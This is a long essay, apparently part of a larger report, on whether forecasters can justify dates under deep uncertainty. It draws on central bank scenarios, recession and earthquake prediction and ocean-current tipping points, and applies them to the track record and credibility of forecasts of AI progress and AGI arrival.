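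In May 2020 the Bank of England replaced its usual forecast with an "illustrative scenario" in which British GDP fell by 14% in 2020 and rose by 15% in 2021. Newspapers reported it as a forecast of the worst slump in three centuries. By August the bank was forecasting again and expected a fall of 9.5% in 2020. The first official estimate was 9.9%, so in this case waiting three months helped a great deal. The scenario depended on assumptions about lockdowns and government support, but many readers ignored them and remembered the 14%. Publishing only one scenario made this mistake easier.

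### How often do economists foresee recessions?

Withholding forecasts does less harm if they would have missed the important events anyway. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counted each year in which a country's GDP fell as a recession, for a total of 153. By April of the year before, the average private-sector forecast had predicted only five of them. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones, so they missed the same recessions.

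Missed recessions are weaker evidence against forecasters than they seem. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that the economy will grow by 2.5% next year and a 15% chance that it will shrink by 2%. Her forecast, averaged over both outcomes, is growth of about 1.8%. If the recession comes, she will seem to have missed it, even though she gave it a sensible probability. Recessions happened in roughly one country-year in ten, so a good forecaster would rarely have put the chance of one above 50% so far ahead.

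However, the study also found that forecasters cut their forecasts during recession years but kept underestimating the depth of the recession until the year was almost over. The difference between an average and a distribution can't explain this slow response.

These results are a good reason for economists to publish the chance of a recession alongside their growth forecasts, but they don't show that economists should stop forecasting.

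### An index that predicted a recession

Someone who has given up on forecasts might instead watch leading indicators, as Saffo recommends. The best-known set for the American economy is the Leading Economic Index, published by the Conference Board, a business research group. It combines ten monthly measures, including new factory orders, hours worked in manufacturing, building permits, share prices, consumers' expectations, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. These measures tended to start falling before past recessions.

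The index began to fall in early 2022, and by that summer the Conference Board was warning of a recession. The index kept falling for almost two years, and the board kept moving the expected start of the recession later. In February 2024 the board announced that the index no longer signalled one. The American economy grew by almost 3% in both 2023 and 2024.

Several of the components went wrong for reasons connected with the pandemic:

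- **Manufacturing.** During lockdowns, people had bought furniture and exercise bikes instead of restaurant meals and holidays. When they switched back, factory orders fell while service businesses were hiring. The index gives manufacturing far more weight than its share of the economy, because factories used to be a good guide to everything else.
- **Interest rates.** Short-term rates rose above long-term rates in 2022, as they had before previous recessions. But many households and companies had locked in cheap loans in 2020 and 2021, so higher rates took much longer to affect them.
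- **Expectations.** High inflation made consumers gloomy, but they had savings from the pandemic and most of them had jobs, so they kept spending.

Most of the ten components were also reacting to the same two events, the end of the boom in goods and the rise in interest rates, so they weren't independent and their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

The index failed because of a structural change, which is when people are told to watch indicators instead of forecasting. Someone who watches an indicator without naming a date is still relying on old patterns, though it may be less obvious. In the summer of 2025, the index again met the Conference Board's criteria for a recession signal, but this time the board used its judgement to overrule the signal and said it did not expect a recession. This may well have been wise, but it means the indicator can't replace a forecaster, because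 a forecaster has to interpret it.

### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold, deep water south. It warms north-western Europe, and according to some models it could collapse if the climate passes a tipping point.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the collapse would happen. Their method relies on how some systems behave near a tipping point. As a bowl slowly gets flatter, a ball inside it rolls further after each small push and takes longer to return to the centre. Similarly, a current approaching collapse should fluctuate more widely, and each fluctuation should last longer.

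Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the paper used North Atlantic sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in. These temperatures showed both warning signs. The paper then fitted a simple mathematical model of a system approaching a tipping point and estimated that the circulation would reach that point around the middle of this century if emissions continue on their current path, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095.

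Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) objected in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. When they applied the method to other temperature records and other stand-ins for the current, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065. They also showed that the method can produce a date for a system that has no tipping point, because the model it fits assumes one.

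The original paper gave an interval seventy years wide rather than a firm prediction, but the interval allowed only for random variation. It assumed that the model was right and that the temperatures were a good guide to the current, and most of the real uncertainty was about those assumptions. A forecaster who replaces a single year with a distribution can therefore still be badly overconfident if the distribution leaves out her doubts about the method.

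Ben-Yami and colleagues concluded only that these data can't date the current's collapse, not that the current is safe. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also given no date, but it stated with "medium confidence" that an abrupt collapse would not happen before 2100. Governments at least learned roughly how likely the experts thought a collapse was within the century, though "medium confidence" leaves room for a risk that many governments would want to insure against.

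### Earthquakes

Seismologists have refused to predict earthquakes for longer than any other group in this section has withheld predictions. The US Geological Survey says that an earthquake prediction must specify the time, place and magnitude, and that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake.

Earth scientists did once try to make a firm prediction, for Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Moderate earthquakes had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or about every 22 years. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) predicted the next one for around 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. Scientists installed instruments across the area, hoping to record early signs. The earthquake came in September 2004, at about the expected place and size but more than a decade late, and the instruments recorded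 no clear warning. Six apparently regular earthquakes were too few to establish a cycle, and close monitoring didn't make up for the lack of a known precursor.

Seismologists still publish the chances of earthquakes. In 2015 the Survey and its partners gave a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the San Francisco Bay area in the 30 years from 2014. If the risk is constant, that is about 4% a year. Engineers can use such a number to decide how strong a hospital should be, though nobody can plan an evacuation around it. After a large earthquake the Survey also publishes the chances of aftershocks over the next day, week, month and year, and updates them as new data come in.

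Scientists can't say whether small tremors will lead to a large earthquake, and officials handled that uncertainty badly in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In March 2009, after months of small tremors, a local technician was alarming residents with his own predictions. The government called a meeting of experts, and an official told the public there was no danger. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court convicted six scientists and the official of manslaughter in 2012, but an appeal court cleared the scientists two years later.

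Nobody can predict earthquakes, but the tremors had made one more likely than usual, though still unlikely. The public heard neither of these facts. An international commission that the Italian government set up after the disaster recommended that authorities regularly publish short-term probabilities, so that people would have more than rumours and reassurance to go on.

### Does any of this apply to technology?

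The central banks had advantages that forecasters of new technology usually lack. They withheld forecasts only briefly. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England resumed within about three months, and the Bank of Canada went nine months between base cases. They received new figures on prices and jobs every month, and could change interest rates soon after noticing a mistake. They also knew roughly what they were waiting for, such as the end of lockdowns or settled tariffs, even if they hadn't set a precise threshold.

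A forecaster who won't say when a technology will arrive may not be waiting for anything in particular. New products and test results appear all the time, but none is certain to settle the date. If nothing short of the technology's arrival would change her mind, she will abstain until a forecast is useless. She could avoid this by saying in advance what evidence would lead her to give a date and when she will next review the question.

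Technology forecasters would also find it hard to produce probabilities like those for earthquakes. Seismologists have records of thousands of earthquakes, including many large ones, and they understand how strain builds up on a fault. There is no such record for a technology that would transform the economy for the first time, so any probability must rely more on judgement. The dispute over the Atlantic current suggests that fitting a curve to a related quantity does not solve this problem.

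Technology forecasters can easily adopt the practice of withholding only the part of a forecast that they can't support. The Bank of Canada kept its inflation forecast for April but dropped its forecasts for later years, and seismologists publish 30-year odds of an earthquake but refuse to name the day. Similarly, a technology forecaster might predict next year's computer chips with some confidence, give a wide range of probabilities for the next decade, and decline to name the year a technology will transform the economy.

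## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Enough forecasts about AI have come due since 2022 to judge their accuracy. Most were made one to three years ahead and concerned things that are easy to check, such as test scores and company revenues. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are harder to judge because most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

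From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that came true.

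| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% probability gives a Brier score of 0.95, and the other group's 8.6% gives 0.84. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

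The four questions all depended on how quickly language models improved, and ChatGPT came out about a month after the tournament ended. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than four separate ones, and they are less damning for the forecasters than four results this unlikely would be on independent questions.

They overestimated progress in other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000. So the AI results don't show that forecasters are generally too cautious about new technology.

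Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

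### Do forecasters who expect fast progress do better?

In December 2024, a project called AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would change in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the 421 participants' median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
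| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

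The benchmark forecasts were good, and two were almost exact. Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts on every benchmark, although the same assumption had been competitive in the 2022 tournament.

These forecasters were self-selected. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of the group expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They may have done well because people with this outlook understand AI better, because forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, or because everyone had learned from the surprises of 2023 and 2024. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

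Even this group badly underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from the question, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total was around $6.4 billion by the end of the year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, scored her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

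### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

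The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but AI didn't really make five years of expected progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Solving two more problems raises the percentage a lot, even though the change in what AI can do is much smaller.

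A later question shows the same tendency. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR, the research group that makes these measurements, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had expected roughly that much progress to take eight months.

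### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is the best-known recent forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI might take over its own development and reach superintelligence during 2027. The group included many numbers so that it could check the forecast later.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of actual events with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario has the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so on this measure the world moved at about a third of the predicted pace. Across all the quantitative predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace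 at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

Some predictions did much better than others:

- **Revenue** was slightly ahead of the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Software benchmarks** were far behind. The scenario has scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%.
- **The speed-up of AI research by AI** was also behind, mainly because the writers had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start of 2025. They had misjudged the present as well as the future.

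Most of the descriptive predictions held up. AI agents appeared, they were impressive but unreliable, and coding agents spread faster than personal assistants.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. But the update had dropped some old predictions from the list, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the increase alone doesn't show that progress sped up. The update also recorded new misses. The scenario has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not appear to have happened, and the public paying much more attention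 to AI than one survey detected.

The group uses the observed pace of progress to adjust its dates. In the scenario, AI begins to improve itself rapidly in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, until December 2027. This assumes that progress will continue at that rate, but the group expected growth in computing power to slow and allowed for a later start, in mid-2028.

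Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as remarkably accurate, but the blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. He does list some errors. Kokotajlo predicted that American restrictions on chip exports to China would come in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He predicted that an AI system would reach human level at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but one did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

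### Which way do the errors run?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. The main exception is SWE-benchVerified, where both the AI Digest respondents and the AI Futures Project overestimated scores. The errors were largest on the questions from 2022, and the typical forecast made at the end of 2024 was much closer to the actual score.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been both too high and too low. Forecasters overestimated public concern, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much research would speed up and how fast company valuations would rise. Epoch AI's article quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect transformative AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by those who expect it later. Revenue is an exception, because it grew faster than nearly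 everyone expected.

A forecaster could respond by raising her benchmark forecasts. That seems reasonable for next year's scores, but she has little basis for similarly correcting an arrival date. A system can pass a test years before companies reorganise their work around it, and forecasts of those later steps have a short and mixed record.

### Arrival dates keep moving

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, run by Katja Grace and her colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that the same survey's date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

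Researchers' forecasts for when machines will outperform people at every task and when they could do every job are 69 years apart, although machines that could do the first could presumably do the second. Even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a question can move the median by 10 to 15 years. A 13-year change between surveys is therefore no larger than the effect of different wording, but the surveys used similar questions, and other methods also moved towards earlier dates. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025.

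The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus celebrated a move to later dates in an article titled *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He also declared that AGI would not come during Donald Trump's second term, a firm prediction that can be checked in January 2029. In January 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a Guardian report, said that the group now expected autonomous AI programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 (*Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). Kokotajlo said at the time that the group's dates had already been later than 2027 when it published the AI 2027 scenario.

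The dates then moved back toward the present. By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

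On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there. The researchers concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The AI Futures forecasters still responded by predicting that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, would probably arrive during 2027. Eli Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress accelerating as it did at only about 4%.

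Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, so these revisions aren't necessarily mistakes. But a forecaster shouldn't expect her next revision to raise or lower her probability on average. If she thinks that her probability a year from now is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, it should be 40% today. Zvi makes a similar criticism of the November revisions. AI companies had been describing faster internal progress for months, and he asks what people had expected to read in a report from inside Anthropic.

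Swings this large suggest that the earlier forecasts rested on little evidence. The median moved by three years because of one report whose main evidence was blacked out, so it is not yet a stable estimate.

### The latest dates

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also quickly shortened his timeline for AGI. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, but Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported an estimate of two to three years. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which makes it harder to read his dates as plain forecasts.

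The table sets his view beside other forecasts published by late 2026.

| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2023 survey) | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Expert panel (April–May 2026) | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
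| Hassabis (2026) | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Zvi |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Zvi |

The panel's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecasts when most of its members will agree that such a system exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. Questions about what panellists will say are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel after critics found an error in how it presented one such question, according to a comment on the institute's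 *Introducing LEAP*.

The 2050 date is also easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If we simply multiply the medians, the panel puts about 20% on AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Since August, the AI Futures group has also made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. The panel's forecasts include the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, so they should be somewhat later even if everyone agrees about the technology.

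But definitions and conditions can't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI. Yet the group gives that milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered before METR's November report, but it would have to raise its estimate a great deal to agree.

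Others who have seen the same report disagree with the group. Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. The writer and technologist Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so both sides could be describing their own evidence correctly.

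Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, a prediction that can soon be scored. Anthropic's definition of the term was too loose to test, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* used a more precise one and put the chance at about 6%.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

Forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions does not help us choose between these dates. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about AI than the least accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people with early and late dates forecast 2025 about equally well.

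Lifland, who expects transformative AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that it is several decades away, disagree largely about what high benchmark scores would mean for the rest of the economy, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still differ by decades on when transformative AI will arrive.

Evidence on forecasts of more than ten years is scarce in any field. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of expert forecasting, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything beyond the obvious ten years ahead. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy declined towards chance after about five years. But in 2023 Tetlock and his colleagues published a study of forecasts made up to 25 years ahead, on slow-moving questions in world politics. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making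 sense of AI* gives the experts' Brier score at 25 years as 0.07.

Always saying 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, which is too easy a benchmark for judging a score of about 0.07. If an event happens 8% of the time, someone who always says 8% also scores about 0.07. A low score on questions about rare changes may therefore show only that the forecaster knows such changes are rare. Transformative AI would be a large and sudden break from the past, so a good record on slow-moving questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict it.

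Sempere, a member of the successful forecasting group Samotsvety, gives several reasons why skill at short-range questions might not transfer to long-range ones. Forecasters improve by making predictions and finding out how they did, which takes decades when the question is decades away. Worse, the habits they learn from short-range questions may be wrong for long-range ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is usually good advice about the next six months, but it could be badly mistaken over thirty years.

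A worse forecaster can even outscore a better one for many years. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another says 0%. There is a two-in-three chance that no catastrophe happens for 20 years. In that case, the second forecaster has a perfect record and the first has a slightly worse one. Similarly, people who dismiss transformative AI each year could score well until the year it arrives.

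You can find a group of good forecasters who will give almost any answer. Samotsvety's members expected more change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, although both groups had strong records. When a government asks "the best forecasters" for a date, the answer therefore depends partly on which forecasters it asks.

Sempere suspects that AI may develop in a way that nobody is considering, much as few people foresaw large language models. He doesn't conclude that people should stop forecasting AI, and he thinks that switching to scenarios for that reason would probably be a mistake. Scenarios may assume even more about the future, and they give no way of noticing when all of them are wrong.

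Forecasts of AI progress over the next year or so have earned some trust, particularly medians from many forecasters that have been checked against a simple trend. They have tended to be too low on benchmarks, and they are much less reliable about what benchmark progress will lead to. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no comparable record, and a forecaster's success with next year's test scores should add very little to our confidence in her date. The remaining questions from the 2022 tournament will help a little. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

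## Is there enough evidence to put a date on transformative AI?

Few forecasters think the evidence supports a firm prediction. Even Kokotajlo, whose best-known scenario is titled "AI 2027", spreads his probability over several decades. Forecasters and critics disagree about what the evidence does support. Some critics doubt that anyone can justify a probability for such an unusual event. Others would accept a range of medians but not a single median. Ord thinks one distribution is justified, as long as it is very broad.

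### Can anyone justify a probability for an unprecedented event?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability. They conclude that none of them works for the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

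Forecasters can reason from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have suggested using the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

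A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government decisions.

A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory can only offer her own judgement and point to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A good record isn't enough to make a forecast credible, since we wouldn't believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year, even if she had an excellent record on elections.

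Track records are especially bad evidence of who exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second does too but never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that Brier scores would need around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, if the two answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, tens of thousands might be enough, still far more than anyone answers.

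Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at governments that use extinction probabilities to justify policy. They think a state that restricts what people can do with AI should be able to explain its reasons to them. They don't object to academics or companies making the same forecasts, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful.

Their argument therefore applies only in part to dates. There are no past cases of transformative AI, but there are years of data on what AI systems can do, how much computing power they use and how much customers pay for them. A forecaster can extend those trends, but has no similar trends for extinction. The problem with rare events mostly disappears too, because forecasters give substantial probabilities to particular periods. If one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%, we will soon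 have some evidence about which was closer.

The lack of a theory is as serious a problem for predicting dates as for predicting extinction. Trends show how fast AI is improving, but nobody knows what level of ability an AI system would need to transform the world. Some researchers have assumed that AGI would need about as much computation as the human brain, and then estimated how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation.

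### Hickman's reply

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about unprecedented events whether or not they use numbers. She was then a product manager at Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in forecasting. Her best example comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay, where they write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is also a forecast about an event with no reference class, and Hickman asks how large they think the increase would be.

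She also argues that numbers let people see where they disagree. One of her examples supports this in a way she doesn't seem to have intended. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which he considers 1% likely. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already gives one in 100,000, ten times his stated figure. If he had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would worry him, nobody could have found the mistake.

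Hickman cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence that forecasts can work without a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Two days before the forecast reached 70%, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

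This is a single success, chosen by someone who worked for the site. The question had a deadline about a year away, and new evidence was arriving every day. A forecaster asked about transformative AI in the 2040s has neither advantage. Hickman argues more convincingly against silence than for trusting any particular long-range number. Her suggestion to give less weight to people whom AI progress keeps surprising is sensible, but short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with long-range views in the 2022 tournament.

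### Would we know when it had arrived?

Narayanan and Kapoor raised a different problem in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). They argue that AGI will be harder to recognise than the first atomic bomb and that its effects will be less sudden. When the Manhattan Project tested its bomb, nobody could doubt that it had succeeded, and the weapon immediately affected the war and world politics.

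AGI is hard to date partly because of how it is defined. If you define it by test scores, you can date its arrival, but the scores may be a poor measure of its usefulness. Metaculus has a question about human-machine parity based on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In 2024 its forecasters gave a 96% chance of parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but thought the definition was too weak to matter for policy.

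If you define AGI by its effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, its arrival date depends on much more than the AI system. An AI can't replace medical researchers, for example, if society won't let it run experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think we could recognise AGI only in hindsight, after businesses and governments had adapted to it. They expect that adaptation to take decades, as it did for electricity and computers.

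This argument applies to transformative AI because the term is defined by AI's effects, so anyone who dates it has to forecast how quickly people will adopt AI as well as how quickly AI will improve. That is a good reason to give a wider distribution, but not to withhold one. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" is itself a rough forecast, based on a reference class of earlier technologies.

They admit that they could be wrong if AI can improve itself without running into bottlenecks. Some effects might then come suddenly, and they recommend early-warning systems for this. The admission matters more now than it did in 2025, since METR concluded this November that AI had roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic. That is far from unlimited acceleration, but electricity did not speed up research into electricity in this way.

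Ord thinks a threshold can be useful even if nobody can say exactly when we cross it. In the Forethought essay, he compares AI researchers to hikers who see a mountain rising into the clouds. They won't notice exactly when they enter the cloud, but they can plan for poor visibility and bring ropes. The vagueness matters most once they are in the cloud. Ord thinks we are starting to reach that point with AGI, so two forecasters with the same expectations might soon disagree about whether it has arrived.

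### Is it coherent to refuse to give a median?

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has written at length on imprecise probabilities, thinks forecasters can have probabilistic beliefs about AGI but shouldn't pretend to know a single median. He asks what evidence favours the median year over one five years later. Widening the distribution wouldn't answer him, because a distribution can span a century and still have an exact median.

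DiGiovanni describes a modeller who has to fill in a number and finds no good reason to prefer 40 to 50, or 50 to 40. He would keep both, along with everything in between. But he wouldn't keep both 2030 and 2060 as median dates for AGI, because he trusts his sense of recent progress enough to rule out 2060.

In the online debate about the model behind *AI 2027*, one participant told DiGiovanni that his position amounted to having no probabilities at all for unprecedented events, because a range of numbers isn't a number and he wouldn't state a median. DiGiovanni replied that he did hold probabilistic beliefs, but imprecise ones, and that the range should widen gradually as events become less like past events.

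One of the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that nobody could determine the model's inputs precisely, but said the work was mainly valuable for offering a framework and making the reasoning visible. DiGiovanni answered that publishing precise numbers could mislead people if the numbers were only illustrative, and that a range would be just as quantitative and would show the reasoning more honestly.

Refusing to give a median is coherent. Suppose an adviser accepts every distribution whose median falls between 2032 and 2045. She can say that arrival by the end of 2031 is less likely than not and that arrival by the end of 2045 is at least as likely as not, and she declines to make either judgment only for the years in between. As with the rain tickets, nobody can make a Dutch book against her if she is free to refuse bets.

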